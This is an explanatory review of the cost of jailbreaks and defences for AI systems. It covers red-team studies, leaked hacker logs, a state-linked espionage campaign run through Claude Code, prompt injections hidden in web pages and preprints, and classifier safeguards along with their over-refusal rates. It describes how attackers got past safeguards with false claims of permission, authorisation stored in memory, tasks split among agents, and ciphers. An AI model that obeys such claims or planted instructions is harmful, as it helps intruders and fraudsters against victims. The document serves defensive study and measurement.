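The rule depends on the attacker's gain, which may be far smaller than the harm. A fraudster who sells a stolen card number for a few dollars can cost its owner much more. The rule also assumes that the attacker weighs costs. Someone who values a single success at, say, $50,000 could justify a $14,000 search for an attack they would use only once, with a 75% chance of working.

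### Reuse, sharing and automation

The rule shows how much a universal jailbreak can save. If a user has 20 forbidden questions and each needs a separate $300 attack, the total is $6,000. A universal jailbreak would cost less even at $5,000, and the user could keep it for later questions.

Sharing an attack spreads the cost of finding it across many people. If an attack costs $14,000 to find and earns $1 per use, one person who uses it 140 times loses $13,860, but a hundred such people who split the cost break even. Someone who copies a published attack pays nothing for the search and profits from the first use. The person who found it need not have made any money, since people also publish attacks out of curiosity or for recognition. So even if a defender shows that an attack is expensive to find, many people may still use it.

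But sharing can also make an attack stop working sooner, because the developer may see it too. If the developer blocks the shared attack after 5,000 uses, the group has lost $9,000. Lowd and Meek asked whether the knowledge needed to beat a frequently retrained spam filter today would still be useful tomorrow.

Automation changes several terms of the rule at once. A program can replace hours of skilled work searching for an attack, then use the result thousands of times before the defender reacts. Automation also makes small gains worth collecting. At a profit of one cent per use, a $300 search takes 30,000 uses to break even, which is impractical by hand but easy for a program if the service permits that many requests.

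### Does a jailbroken model still give good answers?

A jailbreak that gets a wrong or useless answer has little value, even if it counts as a success in a test of refusals. In *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025), Nikolić and colleagues measured how much jailbreaks lower the quality of a model's answers, a loss they called the "jailbreak tax". Because harmful answers are hard to grade, the researchers trained models to refuse questions with known answers, including school mathematics problems, then jailbroke the models and checked their answers.

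The loss varied widely between attacks. PAIR, which uses another language model to rewrite the request, reduced accuracy on the mathematics problems by up to 91%. Many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with examples of compliance, consistently preserved the model's abilities. There was no clear relationship between an attack's success rate and the loss of quality. In a test on Claude 3.5 Haiku with mathematics problems reworded to sound harmful, PAIR and a similar method got answers more than 99% of the time, but accuracy fell by as much as 26%.

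In May 2026, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, reported much smaller losses in stronger models. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models and tested them on five sets of harmless science questions, mostly biology. Most of the jailbreaks came from people who had attacked real safeguards. For each one, the researchers tried ten ways of asking the question and kept the best score, as a careful attacker would. They measured the loss as

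loss = 1 − (accuracy when jailbroken / accuracy without a jailbreak)

The average loss was 33.1% for Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, and 7.7% for Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning effort. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Haiku's accuracy fell from 64.6% to 39.1%, while Opus's fell from 92.4% to 87.3%.

Much of the difference comes from ciphers, which 19 of the 28 jailbreaks use. Weak models often cannot decode the question, so they cannot answer it. Stronger models decode more of the ciphers and have more capacity left for the question. The loss also depends on the task. Opus lost nothing on questions about laboratory protocols, but about 25% on multi-step DNA cloning problems. The cloning problems account for more than 60% of its average loss.

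An attacker would choose the best of the 28 jailbreaks. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated method that searches for text to confuse a safety filter, reduced the accuracy of Opus 4.6 at maximum effort by just 2%. On the three models that Anthropic protects with such filters, it got 92% to 100% of 25 harmful biology requests past the filter. Complicated ciphers could also get past the filters, but they reduced the model's accuracy by about a third. Most of the other jailbreaks hardly ever got past.

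These results fit the earlier ones better than the headline figures suggest, since Nikolić and colleagues had also found attacks that barely reduced a model's performance. Zhu and colleagues add evidence that the loss shrinks as models improve, at least among Claude models, the only ones they tested. They assume that losses on harmless questions carry over to harmful ones.

Longer tasks may be different. In a preliminary test, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training carried out 30 biology research tasks using tools. Nine jailbreaks reduced its score by an average of 40%. The researchers had adapted these jailbreaks from versions for single questions, and a more determined attacker might lose less of the model's performance.

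The break-even rule shows how much these losses matter. Suppose the value of an answer falls in proportion to accuracy, and keep the other illustrative figures for the $300 search:

| Loss of accuracy | Value of a success | Profit per use | Uses to repay $300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2.00 | $1.00 | 300 |
| 7.7% | $1.85 | $0.88 | about 340 |
| 33.1% | $1.34 | $0.50 | about 600 |
| 91% | $0.18 | −$0.37 | never |

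A 7.7% loss of capability would barely deter an attacker if the value of the model's answers fell in proportion. The value may fall faster, though, because someone following a long procedure may need every step to be right, and a novice may be unable to tell which answers are wrong. Zhu and colleagues recommend that developers not count on lost capability when they argue that a model is safe to release.

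### Choosing the weakest provider

Attackers who want information or computer code can usually get it from more than one model, so they will choose the one with the best return. Suppose the $14,000 attack works on a well-protected model, while a less capable model needs only a $300 search. The weaker model's answers are worth $1.50 instead of $2. With the same success rate and cost per use, the attacker earns about $0.63 per use from the weaker model, before the search cost. After 10,000 uses, an attacker would have lost $4,000 on the stronger model or made $5,950 on the weaker one. The stronger model is more profitable only after about 36,500 uses.

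A developer's safeguards reduce total harm only to the extent that the alternatives are worse for attackers. Protecting the stronger model further would not stop attackers who have already chosen the weaker one. The extreme case is an open model whose refusals a user can remove, as Arditi and colleagues did, because attackers then don't need to search for a jailbreak.

The comparison also depends on how much of its ability a jailbroken model retains. Zhu and colleagues found that a jailbroken model's average score was usually close to the ordinary score of a model one or two tiers below it. On GPQA Diamond, Opus 4.5 scored 68.5% when jailbroken, while the older, less capable Sonnet 4 scored 70.2% without a jailbreak. Someone with unrestricted access to a model like Sonnet 4 would therefore gain nothing on such questions from a typical jailbreak of Opus 4.5, but one of the best jailbreaks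 would give them almost all of the stronger model's advantage.

This reasoning applies less to attacks on a particular victim. A spammer who wants to reach one company's customers has to beat the filter those customers use. Someone who plants instructions to steal a firm's documents has to fool the assistant that can read those documents. Attacking a weaker system elsewhere would not achieve either goal, so the victim's own defences matter more.

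### When the incentives favour the defender

The defender has an advantage when disguising an input makes it less valuable to the attacker. Dalvi and colleagues note that a spammer will not alter an email so much that it no longer helps to sell the product. Hardt and colleagues give the example of a message that is useless to its sender without a link to malicious software. A filter that relies on the link is therefore harder to exploit than one that relies on the number of words, which a spammer can change without making the message less useful. Language models offer less of this protection, because a capable model can recover the original request from a heavily disguised one.

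Defenders can also make an attack unprofitable by blocking it early. An attack that must be used 14,000 times to recover its cost is a bad investment if the developer usually finds and blocks such attacks after 1,000 uses. Early blocking is more effective if the attacker then has to search for a new attack and can't just make a small change to the old one.

Defenses have drawbacks too, mainly the harm they do to honest users. Dalvi and colleagues treated blocking a legitimate email as 10 to 1,000 times as bad as letting a spam message through. The best defenses burden attackers much more than they burden everyone else. Suppose a service charges $5 to verify each new account and bans accounts caught misusing the model. An honest customer pays the fee once, but an attacker who loses an account after every ten uses pays an extra $0.50 per use, which halves the $1 profit in the illustration.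 Losing an account after every five uses would eliminate the profit.

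## What do real attackers do?

Most research on adversarial examples assumes an attacker who starts with a given image and must keep every change too small to notice. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) looked for a real product or service whose attackers would face that limit, but could not find a convincing example.

Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to get past a program that compares the video with the original. Viewers want to see the fight, so they don't mind if the streamer crops the picture or films a television screen. A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone that uses face recognition can hold anything in front of the camera. Anyone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down, which takes far less skill than designing the stickers that Eykholt and colleagues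 tested.

Gilmer and colleagues accept that a less noticeable attack can be easier to deny and may go undetected for longer. But an attacker who cannot make an invisible change will use a visible one. They were criticising well over fifty papers that proposed defences against small perturbations and presented them as improvements in security.

Such a defence can even help a crude attacker if it lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs, because the simplest attack is to try ordinary inputs until one fails. Modern Descartes' *An Adversarial Adversarial Paper Review Review* (2018) cites a test in which choosing the worst of ten random shifts and rotations of each image cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 72%.

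### Phishing pages

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues made a similar case from industry experience. Some of them worked at Meta and at the security company Norton. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and found no real incident that stemmed from adversarial examples.

"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients" examined data from a security company that uses deep learning to detect phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. In July 2022, the detector was uncertain about 9,000 phishing pages, which human experts then had to check. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data.

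Two researchers examined 100 of the pages and tried to work out how the attackers had confused the detector. The attackers had used tricks that phishers have used for decades. They changed the style of the company's name on 25 pages, blurred the logo on 23, cropped images on 20 and left the company's name out on another 16. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) reprints these counts.

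This evidence has two weaknesses. The researchers inferred the tactics from the pages and could not ask the attackers what they had done or why. The sample also contained only pages that the detector classified with low confidence, so it would have missed any page built with gradients that the detector confidently classified as safe.

A phishing page also has to fool people. Yuan and colleagues showed screenshots of real and fake pages to 470 volunteers. The volunteers spotted the evasive pages from the company's data more often than ordinary phishing pages, so a phisher who uses crude tricks may fool fewer people. The researchers also altered phishing pages in four ways to evade their own detector. Pages with added typing errors were easier to spot than unaltered phishing pages, but the other three kinds fooled people about as well. The volunteers knew the study was about phishing, so they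 were probably more alert than people usually are.

Later work on a much larger collection also found simple tactics. *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested seven detectors that compare a page's appearance with that of well-known brands. On about 451,000 real phishing pages from 2021 to 2023, the detectors performed markedly worse than they had on the selected examples in earlier studies. In the 6,000 failures examined by hand, some attackers had just removed the logo, and one had written "facebook" in capital letters. In the study's own tests, computed perturbations also defeated detectors that rely on logos, so more elaborate methods were available to phishers.

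### Spam filters and the cost of labour

A real system usually has more parts than the single model that researchers attack. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detection, which has four layers. The first layers block large-scale attacks, including attempts to probe the system with many queries, and much of this blocking doesn't require machine learning. Deep learning is most useful in the last layer, which few events reach.

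Facebook's system does not respond immediately, and its decision depends on several layers, so spammers may get no useful feedback or may not know which of their actions caused a response. This would hamper methods such as HopSkipJumpAttack, which needs a clear answer to every query.

The number of queries is also a poor measure of how much effort an attack takes. In a 2021 contest, teams tried to get phishing pages past a detector whose workings they could not see, using as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but was the last to submit, while the third-place team used 608 and was the first. Both teams relied entirely on their knowledge of phishing.

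Apruzzese and colleagues also reviewed the 1,549 papers that four leading security conferences accepted between 2019 and 2021, and found 88 on adversarial machine learning. Only three of the 88 gave a cost in dollars, and none counted the attacker's labour.

### How much access do attackers have?

In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2024), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues asked 271 people who work with AI in industry what outsiders could see or change in their systems. They compared the answers with the assumptions behind six widely studied attacks, including adversarial examples, data poisoning and model theft.

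All six attacks were possible against some of the systems. But researchers often assumed attackers had too much access, such as more queries than a real service would allow or control of an unrealistically large share of the training data. Companies generally either let outsiders query a model and see its outputs or gave them no access.

Grosse and colleagues point out that some published attacks need few queries, so tight query limits do not make a system safe. They recruited participants through personal contacts, social media and online communities, so the sample may not represent the whole industry. The survey also measured opportunities for attack, which may differ from what attackers do.

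### The case for studying the worst case

Researchers were still debating this in 2026. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* argues that resource-intensive defences against gradient attacks bring little benefit to systems that look for intruders in network traffic, because attackers cannot see such a system's gradients and cannot easily query it.

The main reply is that gradients only speed up a search that attackers can carry out without them. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) makes this assumption about its own attack, which uses gradients to choose which changes to make to a file. An attacker without gradients would try random changes and keep the best ones. If so, a gradient attack reveals existing weaknesses, including some that other attackers would take longer to find. The Boundary Attack supports this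 view because it succeeded against image classifiers without using gradients.

Attackers' habits can also change. Someone who evades a detector by blurring a logo has no reason to try anything harder, but might once the detector recognises blurred logos. If software makes an elaborate attack easy, its past rarity is a poor guide to how often people will use it. The head of AI at the security company Sophos, whom Apruzzese and colleagues quote, says that the main expense for a criminal business is building a tool that produces many different attacks without leaving a recognisable trace, not computing an adversarial example.

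Apruzzese and colleagues answer that defenders have limited budgets and should deal with the most likely threats first. They see value in defences that stop only attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers are more common. Both sides can be right, because a company deciding what to fix this month needs to know which attacks are common, while a company that claims its system is secure needs to know what a determined attacker could do.

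### The logs that hackers left online

Some of the best evidence about attacks on language models comes from the attackers' own computers. Coding assistants such as Claude Code and Codex log what their users type. Some hackers accidentally exposed their logs online, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026).

*Keep going bro, you've got this*, an August 2026 analysis of these logs by security researchers at Cisco Talos, reports that most of the time, users simply claimed to have permission and the model complied. For example, they said that they owned the target computers or that the work was part of a security contest. Some split a job into harmless-looking parts. Others stored a claim of authorisation in the assistant's long-term memory, so that it applied to every later session. The analysis reports no sophisticated encoding or similar technique.

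The cases varied widely in skill and in how the models responded:

| User | Aim | Model's response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice programmer | Build a tool for flooding websites with traffic | Complied, then objected repeatedly | Already had the basic tool when the objections began |
| Bulk emailer | Find out which old addresses still worked | Objected, then accepted an unverified claim about where the addresses came from | A working but faulty mailing system |
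| Spanish-speaking hacker | Break into apps that handle cryptocurrency | Refused | Switched to an uncensored model and copied a database of more than 1,300 users |
| Portuguese-speaking security tester | Find flaws in websites, possibly with permission for some | Refused some requests and carried out similar ones | About 1.9 million password guesses in one attack, all wrong |
| Operators of the Hephaestus toolkit | Run break-ins without human involvement | Little or no objection | Several successful break-ins, mostly in Southeast Asia |

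Hephaestus divided each operation among more than a dozen specialised agents, and none of them had the full plan. Rando and colleagues had warned that attackers could split up harmful questions in the same way.

Most of these people wanted money from fraud, stolen passwords or cryptocurrency. We can't tell how often a false claim of permission works, because Cisco Talos gives neither the total number of logs nor a success rate. Hackers who leave their logs exposed may also be less careful than others, and some of the users may have been legitimate testers.

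Cisco sells security products and has a stake in the debate about safeguards. Cisco Talos' *The story behind the intelligence* argues that safeguards slow down defenders while attackers use unrestricted models. However, the analysis of the logs also includes cases where models refused, and in some of them the user never got what they wanted.

A false claim of permission works differently from an adversarial suffix or a cipher, because the model lacks information that more training on strange inputs would not supply. A request to test a server for weaknesses is legitimate from the owner and criminal from an intruder, and the model usually can't check who is asking. The logs may therefore be a poor guide to attacks on other safeguards, such as those against biological weapons, where claiming to own something would be a less plausible excuse.

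### A state-linked espionage campaign

Even a well-funded group used much the same approach. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation by what the company calls a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

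The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were testing defences. Their software divided each attack into small technical tasks that looked harmless on their own, then assigned them to separate copies of Claude. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as the use of stolen passwords and the choice of which data to take. The group relied mostly on ordinary open-source hacking tools.

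The stolen data had intelligence value, but the operators had to check Claude's results. Claude sometimes reported obtaining passwords that didn't work, or presented public information as an important discovery.

The operators' story worked long enough for them to start the campaign, but their sustained activity set off Anthropic's monitoring. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and banned the accounts as it found them over the next ten days.

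Anthropic wrote this account of attackers using its own model, Claude, and did not name any of the victims. It can see only how people use Claude, so it does not know how often similar groups use other models. It also uses the case to argue that defenders need models like Claude.

Other companies report that attackers are using AI more. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), for example, describes a shift from early experiments to use on an industrial scale. Many of these uses don't require getting past a model's safeguards, so the report doesn't measure how common jailbreaks are.

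### Instructions hidden in web pages

Prompt injections on public websites are easier to count, because researchers can search copies of the web. For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses collected in October 2025 for 3,963 known phrases, then checked the matches by hand, partly in groups. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in every million. Injections found through two other search services brought the total to 15,387.

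Most of these injections had purposes other than theft. About 4,000 of the total were meant to protect a site's content from AI systems, and about 3,000 to reveal whether a visitor was a bot. The most common wording was an instruction to the model to drop its task and produce random numbers. In the main collection, site operators had written about 81% of the injections, and less than 2% came from visitors' comments. About 70% of all the injections were in parts of a page that a browser does not display.

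The injections rarely worked. Khodayari and colleagues ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models were asked to summarise pages containing injections. Smaller models that received the page as plain text complied most often, at a rate of 8%. The rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the models also received the page's structure.

A search for known phrases will miss injections with unfamiliar wording, so the true number is probably higher. The search also makes injections look more alike than they are. Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of the injections they found directly tell the model to abandon its task, but many of the phrases they searched for were commands of that kind. An instruction disguised as an ordinary part of the page would be harder to find and perhaps more successful.

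Google published the results of a similar search in April 2026 and also found that most matches were harmless, because many came from articles about prompt injection. Google used Gemini and human reviewers to remove these, and the remaining matches included pranks, attempts to keep AI systems away, and some malicious instructions, according to SecurityWeek. A few were meant to make the model send private files to the attacker.

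Google researchers saw few advanced attacks and concluded that attackers had not yet used published research at scale, according to a passage quoted in Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*. The number of malicious injections grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, according to daily.dev's *AI threats in the wild*. The researchers did not search social media, where people have also planted injections.

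### Swaying recommendations and reviews

Some injections are a form of advertising. About 1,500 of those that Khodayari and colleagues found were meant to improve someone's reputation. One version, found on 540 pages of a single site, described the page as the authoritative source on its subject and instructed AI systems to trust no other source and cite the page prominently. Another, found on 359 pages of a single site, instructed the model to send its user to a different website. Page counts therefore overstate how many people are behind the practice.

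The site's owner gains if an assistant repeats the claim or sends a customer. Adding a line of hidden text to every page takes almost no effort, so it can be worthwhile even if very few models follow it. Khodayari and colleagues measured compliance when models summarised pages, so their results give only a rough idea of how often such text would change a product recommendation.

Advertisers have also tried to influence AI systems that screen advertisements. In December 2025, researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks found a site that used 24 injection techniques at once for this purpose, as AI Productivity's *Palo Alto Networks Finds Prompt Injection Attacks Actively Weaponized Across the Web* reports. The site's owner may have used so many because they were guessing which would work.

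Researchers have also hidden instructions in their papers to influence AI reviewers. In July 2025, the Japanese newspaper Nikkei reported finding such instructions in 17 preprints, which are papers posted online before formal review. The authors came from 14 institutions in eight countries. Some asked for only a positive review, using white text or type too small to read.

The authors could improve their chances of publication if a reviewer gave the paper to a language model. One of them defended the practice as a way to catch lazy reviewers who use AI where a conference forbids it. That defence would make more sense if the instruction were designed to expose the use of AI rather than to get praise. The newspaper's count of papers containing the text does not show whether any of them got a better review.

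### Attacks that nobody reports

Successful attacks are often harder to find than failed ones. A user whose assistant has followed a hidden instruction may see only an ordinary summary or product recommendation. An editor who receives a favourable review has little reason to search the manuscript for white text.

Skilled attackers are probably missing from the evidence more often than careless ones. Suppose there are 1,000 crude attacks and 100 skilled ones, and investigators discover half of the crude attacks but only 2% of the skilled ones. They will record 500 crude attacks and two skilled ones, so crude attacks will seem 250 times as common when they are actually ten times as common.

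Companies also choose what to publish. A security company can attract customers by describing a growing threat, and an AI developer can improve its reputation by describing an attack it stopped. Neither can report attacks it failed to detect, and victims may prefer to keep quiet.

Cisco Talos argues that safeguards gave little protection, while Anthropic calls its own measures generally effective, but both describe attackers who lied about having permission and split their work into harmless-looking tasks. Because the two companies have different interests, their agreement is strong evidence that attackers use these tactics. The evidence that attackers rarely use more advanced ones is much weaker. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers may be computing gradients without anyone being able to prove it, and they call for forensic research on adversarial examples.

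## Which defences raise the cost of an attack, and by how much?

A defence can be worth having even if someone eventually gets past it, because most attackers have limited time and money. For image classifiers, researchers measure protection by robust accuracy. For language models, they have recently begun to estimate how many hours of expert work or how much money an attack takes.

### Adversarial training

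Adversarial training is the image defence that has held up best against strong attacks. Mądry and colleagues wrote its aim as one formula:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The part in brackets describes the attacker's search for the permitted change δ that most raises the loss L on an image x with the correct label y. The developer chooses weights θ that keep this worst-case loss low on average. In practice, the developer runs PGD on each batch of training images and adjusts the weights to classify the altered images correctly. Every batch needs a new attack, because changes that fooled the network earlier may no longer work.

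Adversarial training is slow. With seven PGD steps, each batch takes seven gradient computations to find the perturbations and one to update the weights, compared with one in ordinary training. It also lowers accuracy on unaltered images, by about eight percentage points for Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, which reached 45.8% accuracy under attack.

Later networks have improved both robust and clean accuracy. Researchers compare them on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that runs the same set of strong attacks on every entry. In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues reached a robust accuracy of about 74% at a budget of 8/255, with a clean accuracy of about 94%. They used a much larger network and a great many artificial training images, which fits Schmidt and colleagues' argument that robustness requires more data. Bartoldson and colleagues also predicted that robust accuracy would level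 off near 90% with further scaling. They estimated that people would do no better, because some of the altered images no longer clearly show the original object.

Developers can choose how much clean accuracy to give up for robustness. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, trained CIFAR-10 networks of two sizes with an adjustable emphasis on robustness. In both, more emphasis raised robust accuracy and lowered clean accuracy. Robey also criticises the training formula, in which the attacker tries to raise the loss. A real attacker wants a wrong label, and a higher loss doesn't always produce one. If the probability of the correct class falls from 90% to 60%, the loss rises but the label stays the same. Robey's alternative has the attacker maximise the lead of a wrong class over the correct one.

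Adversarial training protects mainly against the kind of change used in training. A network trained on faint changes to every pixel may still misclassify a cropped picture or one that contains a printed sticker.

### Randomised smoothing

Unlike adversarial training, randomised smoothing comes with a proof that even a better attack will fail if it makes only small changes to the image. It turns an ordinary classifier f into a new one that adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy with f and returns the most common answer. Each colour value gets its own noise, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ.

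Let pA be the probability that f gives the most common class on a noisy copy, and pB the probability of the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that the new classifier's answer cannot change as long as the attacker moves the image by a straight-line distance of less than

radius = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

With σ at 0.5, pA at 0.9 and pB at 0.1, Φ⁻¹ gives 1.28 and −1.28, so the radius is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

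The proof does not depend on how f works. When an attacker moves the image by a distance d, the noisy copies all move by d/σ standard deviations. This shift lowers pA most when f has a flat boundary at right angles to the shift, and even then pA can fall no lower than Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ), where Φ converts standard deviations into a probability. In the example, a move of 0.64 is 1.28 standard deviations, which at worst lowers the leading class from 90% to 50% and raises the runner-up from 10% to 50%. The leading class still wins at any shorter distance.

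Nobody can calculate pA exactly, so the classifier must estimate it from samples. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each image, and their certificates hold with 99.9% confidence. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the samples show only that pA is at least about 99.993%, which limits the radius to about 1.9 when σ is 0.5. More noise allows a larger radius but makes the images harder to classify. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers within a distance of 0.5 for 49% of test images.

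The certificate guarantees only that the answer will stay the same, even if that answer is wrong. It also covers only short distances. A distance of 0.64, spread evenly over the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image, allows a change of slightly less than 3/255 per value, well under the usual budget of 8/255. A sticker, a rotation or a tighter crop usually changes the image by much more than that, so the guarantee doesn't cover most of the crude methods that real attackers use.

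Prompts have no natural measure of distance, which makes a useful certificate hard to define. Robey's thesis still applies the idea to language models in a defence called SmoothLLM, which makes several copies of a prompt, randomly changes some characters in each, and follows the majority of the model's responses. Optimised suffixes tend to stop working when a few characters change, but jailbreaks in ordinary language keep their meaning, so the method should be much less effective against them.

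### Classifiers that watch the conversation

Many developers now place separate classifiers around a language model to block harmful requests and answers that get past its refusal training. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the best documented of these, which Anthropic designed to stop universal jailbreaks that seek help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

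The researchers began with a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. High-school chemistry is permitted, for example, while purifying restricted chemicals is not. A language model without refusal training then wrote requests and answers of every kind on the list. The researchers translated and reworded these, disguised some with known jailbreaks, and trained two classifiers on the resulting examples.

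The input classifier checks the user's prompt. The output classifier checks the answer as the model generates it, and after every token it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the answer. Checking during generation lets the user start reading at once, but each estimate has to be based on incomplete text.

Sharma and colleagues tested a prototype by inviting 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak and offering up to $15,000 for one. Together, the participants spent more than 3,000 hours, by the researchers' estimate, trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions. None of them got answers to all ten that were even half as detailed as an unprotected model's. One apparent success exploited a programming error that let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

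That prototype refused too many harmless requests for everyday use. The researchers then built a more practical version, which blocked over 95% of a set of automated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. It raised the refusal rate on Anthropic's ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. People spent the 3,000 hours attacking the prototype, not the version with these modest increases.

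People eventually broke a later version. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) reports that a public contest drew about 3,700 hours of attempts in seven days. Four participants got harmful answers to all eight target questions, and one of them had a fully universal jailbreak.

### The 2026 classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) described a successor. The team's own tests had found two weaknesses in the earlier design. Attackers could hide a request from the input classifier by scattering pieces of it through a long harmless text. They could also get the model to answer in a code of innocent-looking words that made sense only to someone who had read the prompt.

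Such disguises make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% on difficult science questions without a disguise, 49% with one disguise and 32.3% with another. This did little to reassure Cunningham and colleagues, because the difference between the two disguises suggests that attackers could find others that reduce the model's ability less.

The remedy was an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt. It was more robust, but it needed 50% more computing power than the earlier pair. To reduce the computation, the researchers added a lighter first check that examines every exchange and passes suspicious ones to the exchange classifier. The first check can be oversensitive because a false alarm leads to further review, not a refusal.

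In the final version, the first check is a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the activations the model has already computed:

probability of harm = logistic( w · a + b )

Here a is the list of activations, and w and b are numbers learned in training. In one worked example, such a probe takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while even a small separate language model takes about 8 billion. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, and the system then combines their scores. The combined score works better than either alone because the two classifiers tend to make different mistakes.

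Cunningham and colleagues paid people to attack each version. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got more than five of eight questions answered in at least half the detail of an unprotected model:

| Design | Safeguard compute, relative to the earlier design | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries by attackers | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
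| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage exchange classifiers | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe and exchange classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

If the earlier design added 23.7% to the computing power needed to run a model, the final design would add less than 1%, although the two designs protected different models.

The gain in robustness is less certain, because the numbers are small. At the earlier design's rate, attackers would have found about 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries on average, and would have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance. No attack on the final version got answers to all eight questions, despite more than 1,700 hours of work. But the same was true of the two-stage version until outside experts using automated tools found universal jailbreaks for it.

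Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported, but they measured 0.073% for the earlier design themselves, so the like-for-like improvement is small. An average over all traffic also hides which users are refused. If 1% of requests concern biology or chemistry and all the refusals fall on them, an overall rate of 0.05% means that the system refuses 5% of those requests, which a working biologist would notice. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe was more likely than the separate classifiers to flag harmless scientific questions.

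Evaluators have started to score models on both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index in December that covers both.

In February 2026, Davies and colleagues showed that automated search can also find universal jailbreaks for the classifiers that Anthropic and OpenAI had deployed.

### Hours of expert work

The British government's AI Security Institute tests safeguards by having its own experts attack them, often in cooperation with the developer. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading models released six months apart. The experts took 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the older model and more than 7 hours to find one in the newer model.

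The government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, calls this a roughly 40-fold improvement. Part of the difference arises because the experts broke the older model with a publicly known jailbreak, so the 10 minutes exclude the time spent inventing it. For the newer model, they had to develop a new one. The comparison is still a fair measure of what an attacker would have faced at the time, but two tests are too few to show a trend across the industry.

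The Institute had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested by then. The jailbroken systems answered about as accurately as a similar model without safeguards. The Institute expects that a novice would take far longer than its experts to develop a comparable attack, but a novice who finds a finished one online can skip that work.

Protection also depends on the subject. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies says that breaking one model's safeguards took about five hours for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Companies have concentrated on biology, and a classifier trained to recognise one kind of content does little about others. Requests about biological weapons may also be easier to block than requests about hacking, because few people have an innocent reason to ask the most dangerous questions about biology.

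The Institute attributes the differences between companies mostly to how much effort each has put into its defences. It argues that even imperfect safeguards on the most capable models give governments and others time to prepare for misuse before weaker or unprotected models catch up.

### The price of a universal jailbreak

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, has tried to express robustness in dollars. In July 2026, its *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues) tested four companies' leading models with the same attacks.

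The researchers collected 67 jailbreaking techniques, most of them adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums. The techniques include fictional settings, claims of authority and encodings, and can be combined in more than 100 million ways. They tried 1,000 random combinations on each model, and an experienced attacker on their team also put together 500 combinations by hand from the same list.

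Running every combination on every request would have cost too much, so Timm and colleagues tested them in three rounds. They first tried each combination on 8 harmful requests in each of five areas, including chemical weapons and cyberattacks. Combinations that worked on at least half of the requests in an area went on to 24 new ones, and those that passed the second round faced all 72 requests for the area. Timm and colleagues counted a combination as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the 72.

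| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by an expert | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |

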